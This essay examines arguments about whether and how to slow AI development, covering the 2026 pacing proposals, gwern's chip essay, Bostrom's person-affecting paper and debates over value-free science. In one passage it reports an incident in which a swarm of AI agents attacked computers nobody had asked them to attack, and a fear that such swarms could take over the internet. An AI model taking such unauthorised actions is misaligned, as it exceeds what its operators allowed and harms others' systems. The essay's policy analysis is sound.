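Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds of answer. One is evidence that some process has already adjusted the quantity to a good level, as evolution has adjusted the human heart rate. No comparable process has adjusted the speed of AI research. A more promising answer is that changing the pace would itself take too much money and effort. Someone can think that a slower pace would be better, but not by enough to justify the inspectors and treaties, and that a faster pace would not justify the subsidies. This answer is adequate, but it accepts that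 a slowdown could be desirable and objects only to the means.

A third answer is that the effects of any change are too uncertain. Bostrom and Ord point out that a change with uncertain effects may turn out better than expected as well as worse. The answer is weaker still for AI, because continuing at the present pace also leads to machines nobody has tried. It also isn't enough to say that things have gone well so far, since the disputed systems don't exist yet.

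The test doesn't work against people who object to interference on principle, because they aren't making a claim about consequences. It also doesn't apply to people who want AI to go faster or slower, but they face a similar question about where to stop. Anyone who supports a six-month pause should be able to say why six years would be worse. A good answer would be that most of the useful safety work fits into six months, or that a rival would catch up after that.

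Defenders of the status quo also need to say what they want to preserve. Amodei believes AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI increasingly helps build its successors. If he is right, returning to the pace of early 2026 would require a slowdown, and leaving companies alone would mean accepting a much faster pace.

Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test for people who appeal to the cost of change. Imagine that governments respond to this acceleration with rules that hold AI to its old speed. Years later the acceleration fades on its own, but the rules remain and everybody is used to them, so AI now advances more slowly than it did before. Should governments repeal the rules? Someone who would keep them thinks a slower pace is better and was put off only by the trouble of getting there. Anyone who would repeal them needs a reason other than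 the cost of change, because repeal is now the change.

### Will the technology come anyway?

If advanced AI is bound to arrive on schedule, no measure can delay it, and premise 4 fails. But people who call a technology inevitable may mean only that nobody can stop it forever, and evidence for that doesn't show that nobody can delay it.

Grace traces the idea that nobody can stop technological progress to Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible unless they effectively stop doing research. The conjecture contains no dates, so it is compatible with a delay of ten years or a hundred. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also observed that when a policymaker wants to cut funding for a dangerous field, scientists say the cut is futile because somebody else will do the research, but they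 almost never say this about an increase in funding. If extra funding makes a technology arrive sooner, a cut should delay it.

Grace suspects that people slip from one claim to the other because they treat every force as unlimited. They count a delay as zero if it can't last forever, and they call a rule worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. Her main evidence against inevitability is a list of technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, even though she guesses they are valuable. The list includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, recreational drugs and the genetic modification of humans. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Countries have adopted similar restrictions on human cloning without an explicit agreement, even though a country that ignored them might gain an advantage.

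She also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. If such large demand did not speed up penicillin's development, a moderate obstacle might slow AI considerably.

This is good evidence that people can delay valuable technologies, but not that they were wise to do so. According to Grace, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while this common bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is evidence that regulation works, but also that it can have harmful side effects. Grace also remarks that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it, because badly made rules slow things all the time, but such rules could slow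 safety research too. Few technologies on her list had as much money and military interest behind them as AI has now.

Grace quotes several critics who thought that trying to slow AI was a mistake. The blogger Scott Alexander feared that campaigners would mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies. She replies that racing may be a mistake even when a rival is racing. In one of her models, unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival spends everything on speed, and whoever spends everything on safety has no chance of winning. The best choice is still to spend everything on safety, because half the benefit of that work also reaches the rival. She admits that the model is crude and that the best choice depends on the numbers used.

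Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, predicted that regulation would fail because voters and businesses like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected that trying to regulate AI would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. The restrained technologies on Grace's list fairly answer his first point, since many of them promised jobs or cures. His second point is weaker now, because by July 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed a request for tools to slow AI down.

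Yudkowsky made the most direct argument that delay is useless. He wrote that if the leading laboratories stopped, Facebook's would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace answers that an extra year is worth having because a few of the world's eight billion people might do something useful in that time, and because politics can change quickly, as it did when Covid spread in February 2020. Yudkowsky made an exception for a complete halt to hardware and software progress everywhere, which the treaty he later supported is meant to bring about.

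Amodei has since criticised the early calls for delay on different grounds. He compares pausing in 2023, when models were much weaker, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is an objection to premise 2, and it doesn't show that a delay was impossible. It also leaves out Grace's point that time can be useful outside the laboratory.

She guessed, on little evidence, that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown. This guess got a partial test in the autumn of 2026, when several of those leaders said publicly that they were convinced. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. Anthropic had put off training its next model for six weeks, and OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable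 models in September. The leaders could delay their own companies' work, but their agreement was not enough to slow the whole industry.

### The public arguments of 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July defended premise 1 briefly. They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control. They assumed that people would use extra time well, and they didn't discuss what people would lose by waiting.

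They could leave this out because they were asking only for the tools to slow AI, not for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Someone who thinks a slowdown today would be harmful can consistently support building the tools. They are worth building if the chance of needing them, multiplied by the good they would then do, exceeds the cost of building them plus the harm from misuse. The signatories said little about misuse, although a government that has the tools could use them too early or for too long.

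Some signatories did want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that going slower would provide "much-needed time". OpenAI's more cautious corporate endorsement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, referred to a need for pacing "at some point in the future". A signature therefore shows that the signatory supports the tools, but not that they want to use them now.

Amodei does want AI to slow down now, and his two essays together come closer to a complete argument. As evidence of the danger, he cites AI's growing role in building AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also argues that an extra year or two of safety research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

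Amodei is less convincing about how small the risk can become. In Part 2 he denies that building AI is like rolling dice, with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The claim matters a great deal because it is one of Amodei's three reasons for rejecting a full pause, along with the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first. If safety would take ten years of work instead of two, the slowdown he wants is too short.

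His main measure would also provide less time than he thinks would help. He wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later models. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it continued throughout. The six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

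These estimates are uncertain, and Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait and block dangerous training. But by these estimates, the basic waiting period provides much less than the year or two he hopes for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but after reading the second he thinks 85 is closer, and he wants the car to stop. Lifland thinks many years of delay are necessary, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Lifland and Amodei agree that AI is dangerous and that more time helps, but they disagree mainly about how much time safety requires.

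Amodei pays some attention to side effects. He wants a defined legal procedure for blocking a model, to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions, and he wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they obey the new rules.

On the day he published Part 2, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, so the burden of proof would fall on the developer. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman would measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

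Altman and Brockman's argument rests mainly on the value judgement that it would be better never to build superintelligence than to give up humanity's control over its future. Most people might agree, but the actual choice is between different probabilities of losing control. Altman and Brockman don't say whether a 1 per cent chance would be acceptable, and premise 3 depends on how high a chance is acceptable.

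They also warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. More time to align models would not solve that problem, though time for people to improve their own abilities might. Altman and Brockman allow for this, because their limits would rise with improvements in human abilities as well as in safety methods.

Their proposal is weakest on premise 4. As Constantin notes, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle of a moving limit, since building codes also change as engineering improves. But a moving limit restrains a company only if somebody outside the company can refuse to move it.

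David Sacks attacked Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. A $10 million audit takes 0.1 per cent of the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, and all the annual revenue of one that earns $10 million.

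This is an objection to premise 5. It could be correct even if AI is dangerous and a slowdown would help, so it doesn't refute the desirability premise. Legislators could meet much of it by applying the rules only to the most capable models, as Amodei proposes. But that would exempt smaller models, which safety advocates also worry about because anyone can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

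In September Sacks told the companies to slow down voluntarily and, according to Constantin, to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". But competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Sacks's case is stronger for a company acting alone, since Anthropic needed nobody's permission for its 14-day wait and could have chosen a longer one.

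### Does the speaker's interest matter?

Anthropic stands to gain from some kinds of slowdown. Karpf pointed out in September that it was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in the lead may benefit when everyone has to slow down. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading when Amodei published Part 2. Investors may have thought the rules would protect the company from competitors. They may also have been relieved that the proposed delay was so short, so the rise is weak evidence of Amodei's motives.

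An argument can be sound even if the people making it stand to profit. Anyone can check whether extra time helps safety research, or whether a 90-day wait would delay AI by two months or five, without asking who profits. Critics have interests too, since lighter rules benefit start-ups and their investors.

A speaker's self-interest matters more when the audience has to take their word for something. Outsiders can't easily verify how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic, or how much OpenAI lost by pausing in September. They should be most sceptical when a company's private evidence supports a policy that benefits the company, as with the claim that AI is too dangerous for newcomers but safe with the current leaders. An admission that harms the speaker deserves more trust, though a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also be good advertising.

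Outside evaluators with access to the companies could replace some of this trust with evidence. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The choice of evaluator can also be disputed, as when Sacks questioned the independence of METR, one of the best-known. A government could reduce such disputes by choosing the evaluators itself and publishing what they find.

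## What happened when writers left the question of desirability aside?

Some writers have set aside whether a slowdown would be good and studied a narrower question. In 2012 gwern assumed that slower progress in chips was desirable and asked whether anyone could bring it about. In 2026 Bostrom assumed that only existing people count and asked when they should want superintelligence. Both stated their assumptions, but some readers still took the results as advice.

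### An assumed case for slower chips

In the opening paragraph of *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern argues that brain emulation needs enormous computing power, that cheap computing power depends on a few expensive chip factories, and that governments could therefore delay emulation by regulating the factories. He then lists four claims that he will defend about the effect of hardware on AI and the concentration of the chip industry, but he does not include the claim that slower chips would be good.

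He reaches that question several paragraphs later, under the heading "Downsides". Regulation would make processors more expensive and upset many businesses, whose plans depend on Moore's law holding for another decade or more. He writes that "Poverty kills", and that any delay in economic growth does too. The reasons for accepting these harms are much less certain than the harms themselves. Nobody can observe emulations or designed AI before somebody builds them, and once one of them exists, it no longer matters which would have come first. The reasons therefore rest on argument alone, and since even mathematicians publish faulty proofs, people should trust legal or economic arguments much less than mathematical ones.

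A case for slowing chips would therefore have to be very solid, and gwern calls it "a case I cannot make nor will make here". In the next sentence he assumes somebody has made it and turns to whether a slowdown is feasible, which he considers an easier question.

In this frank disclaimer, he gives strong reasons to doubt his own assumption and admits that he can't defend it. But it comes after the summary and the introduction, and neither tells readers that he takes no position on whether a slowdown would be good. Later, he considers whether chip makers would respond to regulation by building many small factories, and answers that this would raise prices and slow development "exactly as intended". He presumably means as the imagined regulator intended, but the phrase makes him sound like a campaigner for a slowdown.

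### How readers took the essay

Gwern posted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often write about AI risk. One reader objected that he seemed to be trying to solve something that wasn't obviously the main worry, since better computers help people design drugs and save oil. Gwern answered that he was asking only whether the chip industry was vulnerable and whether slowing it would delay emulation. Whether anyone would want to slow the industry "depends on some pretty difficult utilitarian calculuses", he wrote, and slower growth would have "horrific opportunity costs". The essay set the same condition, but only readers of the comments saw him repeat it.

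Other readers thought Gwern was encouraging violence. At the time, the summary referred to attacks on chip factories without making clear whose attacks he meant. One reader asked whether he was suggesting such attacks, and another said they would rather share the planet with uploaded minds than with people who bomb factories. A third asked who he imagined would want to stop Moore's law, terrorists or states. That question was useful because Gwern had assumed a slowdown was desirable without making clear enough who was supposed to want it, and some readers concluded that he did.

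Later that year, a reader who posts as Epiphany told him that the essay was "haunting the site". Several people had found it disturbing, and according to Epiphany one had left LessWrong because of it. Epiphany said the misunderstanding arose because the title asked how you would stop Moore's law, which led people to expect methods that the author recommended. They read about attacks in the summary, thought of terrorists, and left before they reached his conclusion that terrorism would not work.

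Gwern then retitled the essay, rewrote the summary to make the logic clearer, and said at the start that terrorism would be ineffective. The summary now refers to "global regulation of chip fabs" (chip factories). He also reworked the introduction to give more background, and deleted the copy on LessWrong so that people would have to read the current version on his site.

Gwern thought the member who left must have been a careless reader, but he also gave a better explanation, which was that he had spent scores of hours studying terrorism and considered it so obviously useless that "nothing needs to be said about it". Readers who hadn't done that work couldn't know what he found obvious.

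These changes addressed the suspicion of violence, but readers could still expect an argument for slower chips. By October 2013, when gwern posted *Slowing Moore's Law* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, its subtitle was "Why You Might Want To and How You Would Do It". One reader quoted the statement that emulations are "frequently regarded" as dangerous and complained of "An ~8000 word article based on this one sentence". Another replied with a passage from a paper on emulation, which cited several writers who had suggested that fast-multiplying emulations could cause human extinction. The reply showed only that people held this view, without establishing whether it was correct.

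Gwern replied that he had written about 7,900 words on the economics and weaknesses of chip factories, and about 100 on how he became interested in them. The essay would have been much the same if he had introduced himself as an Intel shareholder who wondered what might hurt his investment.

This is a good test, and most of the essay passes it. Removing emulation leaves the evidence about the cost and concentration of factories just as strong. Only the claim that hardware affects which kind of AI arrives first loses its purpose. The reader was therefore wrong about what the essay depends on, but right to expect reasons, given its title. Gwern partly blamed the site's moderators, who had replaced the title he chose for that audience with the essay's own. He also admitted that he cared "very little for the 'why'".

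One participant had forgotten the disclaimer by the end of the first reading, then went back to the beginning and found it. To this reader, gwern seemed to be "sabotaging" his own argument by saying he couldn't justify a slowdown and then writing thousands of words about how to achieve one. The essay's current title, which ends "How It Could Happen", fits its contents better.

### A paper about existing people

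Bostrom gives his main assumption more prominence. The subtitle of his 2026 paper is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", the abstract mentions "a person-affecting stance", and a section near the beginning explains both. He calls considerations mundane if most educated people today would not find them outlandish, so he excludes digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He leaves the impersonal view for future work. Near the end he writes that his discussion "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", and repeats this in the conclusion.

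At the top of the LessWrong version, Bostrom added a note advising readers not to fixate on the exact numbers and emphasising that anyone who wants to know which date is best overall must take account of other important factors. On his website, he wrote that it becomes "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but on LessWrong he changed this to "plausible". "Plausible" is better, because the claim doesn't follow from the person-affecting view alone. It also depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and what it could do for medicine.

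A critic in the comments thought these warnings were not enough. The critic accepted that philosophers can usefully explore views they don't hold, but said that Bostrom did not stick to the usual "if X then Y" form and repeatedly slipped into statements about what is true or best, all things considered. The critic's example was the comparison with risky surgery, which Bostrom makes without adding that it holds only if future generations don't count.

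The paper gives this critic some support. Bostrom says that the results of his first model hold from a "mundane person-affecting perspective", and his conclusion describes an extremely high risk as tolerable "with the given assumptions". His later models include more considerations. But he headed the table of the first model's results "Acceptable AI-risk", although its first figure, 97.1 per cent, is only the break-even point for average life expectancy. When a reader attacked the idea of accepting such a risk, Bostrom answered that the model was not meant to show that it was acceptable.

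The conclusion has a similar problem. Just after denying that he supports any particular policy, Bostrom offers a "possible practical upshot" for anyone who wants one, which is to build fast and pause late ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He introduces this advice cautiously but doesn't mention that it depends on counting only existing people.

Clark (2026) summarised the paper in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter about AI research, under a heading that ends "so we should go for it". In a second heading, he added that slowing down might make sense at the very end but would be risky. He turned both halves of Bostrom's slogan into a recommendation. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he is close to the decisions that the paper could influence.

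### Was the title clear enough?

The critic also said Bostrom should have put his central assumption up front. "More up front than in the title?" Bostrom asked. The critic replied that considerations for existing people are not the same as the person-affecting view Bostrom used, because existing people care about what happens after they die.

The critic is right that someone could agree to consider only existing people without realising that the models leave out those people's hopes for humanity. Bostrom mentions such hopes in a footnote, as one reason people's stated preferences may differ from what is best for them personally.

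One reader used Bostrom's basic model to test how much the omission matters. The reader supposed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and looked for the latest launch date this would allow. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from 9.4 years to about 19.6, and the risk at launch falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and falls at the same rate, the wait grows from zero to about five years.

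In the first example, concern about the future changes the launch date more than discounting, a better quality of life or risk aversion does. Bostrom gives each of those three a table. He could have warned readers much more effectively by adding one for concern about the future, to show how sensitive his dates are to it.

### Dividing a hard question

Bostrom told his critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it overall. He thought it might still be part of a better, more complicated view. It might also deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", in which someone unsure which moral theory is right imagines delegates from several theories negotiating over what to do. If ethics is complicated, he wrote, we may have to "isolate and analyze one element at a time".

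He added that academic philosophers routinely work out what follows from a position, especially one that other philosophers take seriously. His earlier papers had done this for the impersonal view, which he thought was even further from how governments make decisions. He asked whether the critic would condemn those papers too.

The critic would not, because those papers seemed closer to good decision-making and at least some of them argued for their moral assumptions. The first reason is a disagreement with the person-affecting view, so it can't support a complaint about how Bostrom presents that view. A requirement that a paper keep repeating its moral assumption would apply whether or not the reader shares the assumption.

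The second reason is stronger. Bostrom defends some value judgements in the 2026 paper, such as his rejection of the idea that a life is complete at about 70. He does not examine the person-affecting view in the same way, although far more depends on it. A reader who sees him argue for the smaller judgements might reasonably think that he accepts the person-affecting view too.

Another participant thought the view was worth studying anyway because people often use it to justify building advanced AI. If so, knowing what it implies is useful even to those who reject it.

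Dividing a question works only if somebody eventually combines the answers. Until then, people may act on the part that has been answered. Bostrom had already said that the impersonal half of his analysis might never be done.

### The "deniability clause"

Häggström was harsher, calling the passage that leaves the impersonal view for later "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone objected to a reckless recommendation, he wrote, Bostrom could say that it wasn't his, only the result of a calculation. Häggström called this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. He admitted that the exchange he described was hypothetical.

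Bostrom's replies on LessWrong are poor evidence of a tactic. They resemble the defence that Häggström imagined, but an author who was honestly exploring a view would say the same things when challenged. What Bostrom wrote before anyone objected is more useful evidence, but it is mixed. He states his limits several times, but he also puts the slogan in his abstract and writes that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

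Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he postpones, because the postponed work may never appear if misaligned AI arrives first. No disclaimer could meet this objection, since it would apply even if every sentence in the paper began with "if". But the objection sets a high standard, because nobody can analyse every moral view at once and Bostrom had published the impersonal case for caution more than twenty years earlier.

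Häggström's worry about influence is more persuasive, and it applies to arguments for caution as well as arguments for speed. Bostrom had earlier claimed that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. That claim rests on the impersonal view and favours extreme caution. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he was "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take it literally. He now says that his warning applies with even greater force to the 2026 paper, which he fears will encourage Amodei.

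A second LessWrong critic expected people to quote the paper loosely, keeping the surgery analogy and the slogan but forgetting the limits. Bostrom agreed this was plausible, but said he had "no comparative advantage" in staying on message and suspected that trying much harder would remove whatever value his work had. Another reader answered that comparative advantage is a reason to get help from others, and that he knew plenty of people who would gladly give it. That answer is convincing, because the most useful changes would have been small. Bostrom could have renamed one table and added "if only existing people count" to the slogan without weakening any of his results.

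### Facts and advice

Gwern assumed that a slowdown would be good, but the paper's conclusions about factories and governments don't depend on that assumption, so people who oppose a slowdown can use them too. *Slowing Moore's Law* mentions that a war over Taiwan would interrupt the world's supply of chips. A government needs to know how few factories there are whether it wants to protect that supply or restrict it.

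Bostrom drew conclusions about what is best, assuming a moral view that mostly favours speed. Some of his points hold without that assumption. For instance, safety researchers may learn fastest once the finished system exists, and a badly run pause may do harm, whether or not future generations count. But his launch dates would change without the assumption, often by decades.

A reader who misses gwern's disclaimer may therefore think he wants a slowdown, but what they learn about chips is still correct. Missing Bostrom's could lead them to believe he has shown when humanity should build superintelligence, although he has only calculated what would be best for people now alive.

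Bostrom disclosed his assumption earlier and more often than gwern did, and he needed to. Gwern was more open about his doubts. He said in the essay itself that he couldn't make the case for his assumption, whereas Bostrom's clearest statement that he would not defend the person-affecting view came in the comments. Gwern's conclusions also stayed within his assumption, apart from an occasional phrase. Bostrom's calculations did too, but his abstract and conclusion sometimes went beyond it.

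### Studies of pausing AI

People who study the practical side of a pause don't have to leave aside whether it is desirable. Scher and colleagues, for example, openly favour a long halt. Readers know the purpose of their draft treaty's details, and can still judge separately whether inspectors could find a hidden cluster of chips. Someone who opposes the treaty could use the same details to work out how to enforce a much shorter pause.

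*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* instead leaves open whether a slowdown is desirable. This uncertainty is a reason to prepare for a slowdown without starting one, so it affects the proposals, unlike gwern's assumption.

In their survey on digital minds, Caviola and Saad set feasibility aside and asked only about desirability, the opposite of what gwern did. This kept doubts about enforcement from lowering the ratings, but some participants may have been rating a narrow ban on conscious machines and others a pause in much of AI.

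## When may a writer assume a premise without defending it?

A writer may leave a premise undefended as long as the conclusions stay conditional on it and readers can easily see that they do. But if people could do a lot of harm by acting on the premise when it is false, the writer should do more than assume it.

### If P, then Q

A conditional claim has the form "if P, then Q". Suppose an analyst writes that if slowing AI would be good, governments should license chip factories. The analyst has not claimed that slowing AI would be good, or that governments should license anything. A legislator who wants to act on the conclusion has to accept P as well as the conditional claim. If the legislator is 90 per cent sure that licensing is right given P, but only 60 per cent sure of P, the argument justifies 54 per cent confidence in licensing. Perfect reasoning by the analyst could raise that only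 to 60 per cent, because the legislator would still have the same doubt about P, which the analyst did not defend.

If the premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but it would need a different argument. For example, even if slowing AI would be harmful, governments might have a good reason to license chip factories, such as keeping chips away from hostile armies.

Conditional claims are also useful to people who reject P, because an absurd conclusion is a reason to doubt the premise. For example, if discounting the future leads a planner to accept certain extinction in a century, that is a reason to doubt that the future should be discounted.

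Sometimes a claim doesn't depend on the "if" attached to it. In the philosopher J. L. Austin's example, "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", the biscuits are there whether you want them or not. Gwern's facts about chip factories likewise hold with or without his premise, whereas Bostrom's launch dates change when his moral premise does. Writers can test whether a conclusion depends on a premise by deleting the premise and checking what is left.

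### Means and ends

In *Science as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber gave a classic defence of leaving values aside. He argued that science can explain things and help to justify a position, but cannot explain why the position is worth holding. Labaree (2019), in *Max Weber's "Science as a Vocation"*, draws on this to advise scientists not to use their authority to support policies that depend on values.

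The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) applied the same division to economics in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He thought economists could assume any value judgement and work out what follows, in the form "If you want to do this, then you must do that." For example, a tariff on wheat is wasteful if the aim is to give consumers what they want at the lowest cost. If the aim is to secure the food supply in case of war, an economist can call the tariff wasteful only by showing that some other measure would do so with less sacrifice.

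Robbins thought this division would save people from pointless arguments. He imagined a committee of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would probably never agree on whether lending at interest is moral, but they could agree on what happens when a state regulates interest rates, or at least produce a majority report from which Lenin might dissent.

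Neutral analysis can also show people that they want incompatible things. Robbins's example was that a country cannot keep both its prices and its exchange rate stable when conditions change at different speeds at home and abroad. Similarly, a government may want a decades-long pause in AI development, chips that keep improving, and inspectors who visit only the largest data centres. An analyst can explain why these goals conflict without saying which one the government should give up.

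According to Colander, in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, Robbins wanted economists to keep value judgements out of the science of economics, but believed that applied policy work must include them. So his argument supports an author who only reports how governments could slow chip-making, but not one who recommends doing so and calls the recommendation neutral.

This defence is also limited because Weber and Robbins were writing about values, while the desirability premise is largely factual. An author who leaves out the premise because they consider all of it a matter of values also leaves out the evidence for and against it.

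### How much evidence is enough?

Even a study that sticks to facts may depend on values. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

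In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys. The same evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict suits both. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability that the vaccine is safe and let the doctor and the vet decide for themselves.

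Rudner had already considered this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about that probability, and has to decide when the evidence for the hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that Rudner's argument was one of the weightiest objections to his view and might be fatal to it, but he still thought Rudner was wrong about what scientists do.

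Jeffrey's advice is good for forecasters, even if his theory has gaps. A forecaster who calls a treaty "enforceable" has decided for every reader how likely it must be that violations are caught. Giving the percentage lets readers decide for themselves, which matters because a 70 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre may be enough for a diplomat considering a six-month trial but far too low for one considering a thirty-year halt.

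In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed that scientists make such choices long before they report a result. She examined research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin for two years, and regulators relied heavily on the study. Three sets of experts, the first from Dow and one working at the request of the paper industry, counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat liver. In the last count, seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote.

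If a pathologist treats every doubtful case as harmless, dioxin will look safer than it may be, and people could get cancer as a result. Treating every doubtful case as a tumour may impose needless costs on industry. The choice of theory matters even more. Countries that assumed dioxin has a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries that assumed it has none. Legislators usually don't hear about these choices, so Douglas argued that scientists have to think about the consequences themselves.

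She did not mean that scientists may believe whatever they like, since wanting something to be true is never evidence for it. Values also matter little when a mistake is very unlikely or would affect nobody outside the field. But few forecasts about AI meet either condition. When a model misbehaves in a test, for instance, researchers must decide whether it was pursuing a goal of its own or was confused. Someone who fears extinction more than delayed medicines may count more of the doubtful cases as warnings, and will then forecast a larger benefit from slowing down.

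### Can careful wording keep values out?

The philosopher Gregor Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, defends the principle that moral and political values should not be part of the justification for a scientific finding. He argues on democratic grounds that if experts build their own values into their findings, a few unelected people end up choosing society's goals. He thinks experts can avoid making value judgements by wording their findings carefully.

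Betz pointed out that Rudner's argument works only if experts must give unqualified answers. They can instead try every reasonable option at each doubtful step and report the range of results. In the dioxin case, they could give the highest and lowest tumour counts, both with and without assuming that a safe dose exists. If they know very little, they can say that some outcome is possible, or that they have no idea. Betz thinks a claim can always be weakened until it is as certain as the claim that plutonium is toxic, and nobody has to worry about the moral consequences of being wrong about something that certain.

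His example is the guidance for authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The guidance lists six levels of knowledge. At the lowest, scientists barely understand a process, and the authors should explain that. At the next, scientists know whether something will rise or fall but not by how much. The authors should give a full range of outcomes, with a probability for each, only at the highest level.

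Betz's method also covers moral premises. An expert can write that a policy is advisable given certain values. In a footnote, Betz says that scientists who put an assumption after "if" no longer maintain it themselves, and he adds that Douglas recommends the same thing. This is the best philosophical support for assuming that a slowdown is desirable and then studying how to achieve it.

Douglas objected in a later book that experts must still decide whether their account of the uncertainty is accurate enough, which is itself a moral judgement. Betz replies, correctly, that they can always claim less, but this can make their advice less useful. An analyst who says only that a pause might help and might do harm is certainly right, but tells a legislator little. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a response to Betz, argues that even the IPCC cannot avoid having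 to "translate" its claims. Betz accepts that advice may sometimes be so careful that policymakers ignore it, and he wants more research on whether this does harm.

He is right that authors can avoid endorsing a value by writing "if". But other people may drop the "if" when they repeat the finding, and the authors still had to choose which assumption to study.

### Choosing the question

Defenders and critics of value-free science agree that choosing a research question involves a value judgement. The defenders usually add that scientists make this choice before the research starts, so it doesn't affect the result. Rudner thought arguments based on the choice of problem were too weak to prove his case against value-free science, and Douglas distinguishes this choice from the judgements scientists make within a study.

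Those who defend assuming a premise are right about a single study. Someone who spends months on how governments could slow chip-making, and none on how they could speed it up, has shown what they consider important, but may still count the factories correctly. But when many people choose the same question, legislators can get a slanted picture of their options even if every study is accurate. If ten teams work out how to enforce a pause and nobody works out how to get new medicines to patients sooner, legislators will have a detailed plan for the pause and only a vague wish for faster access to medicines.

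### Mapping several routes

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, propose a way to reduce this slant in climate research. They reject the idea that experts can find the one right policy. They also reject what they call the decisionist model, in which politicians choose a goal and experts find the means. A study that assumes a slowdown is desirable and covers only how to bring it about follows that model.

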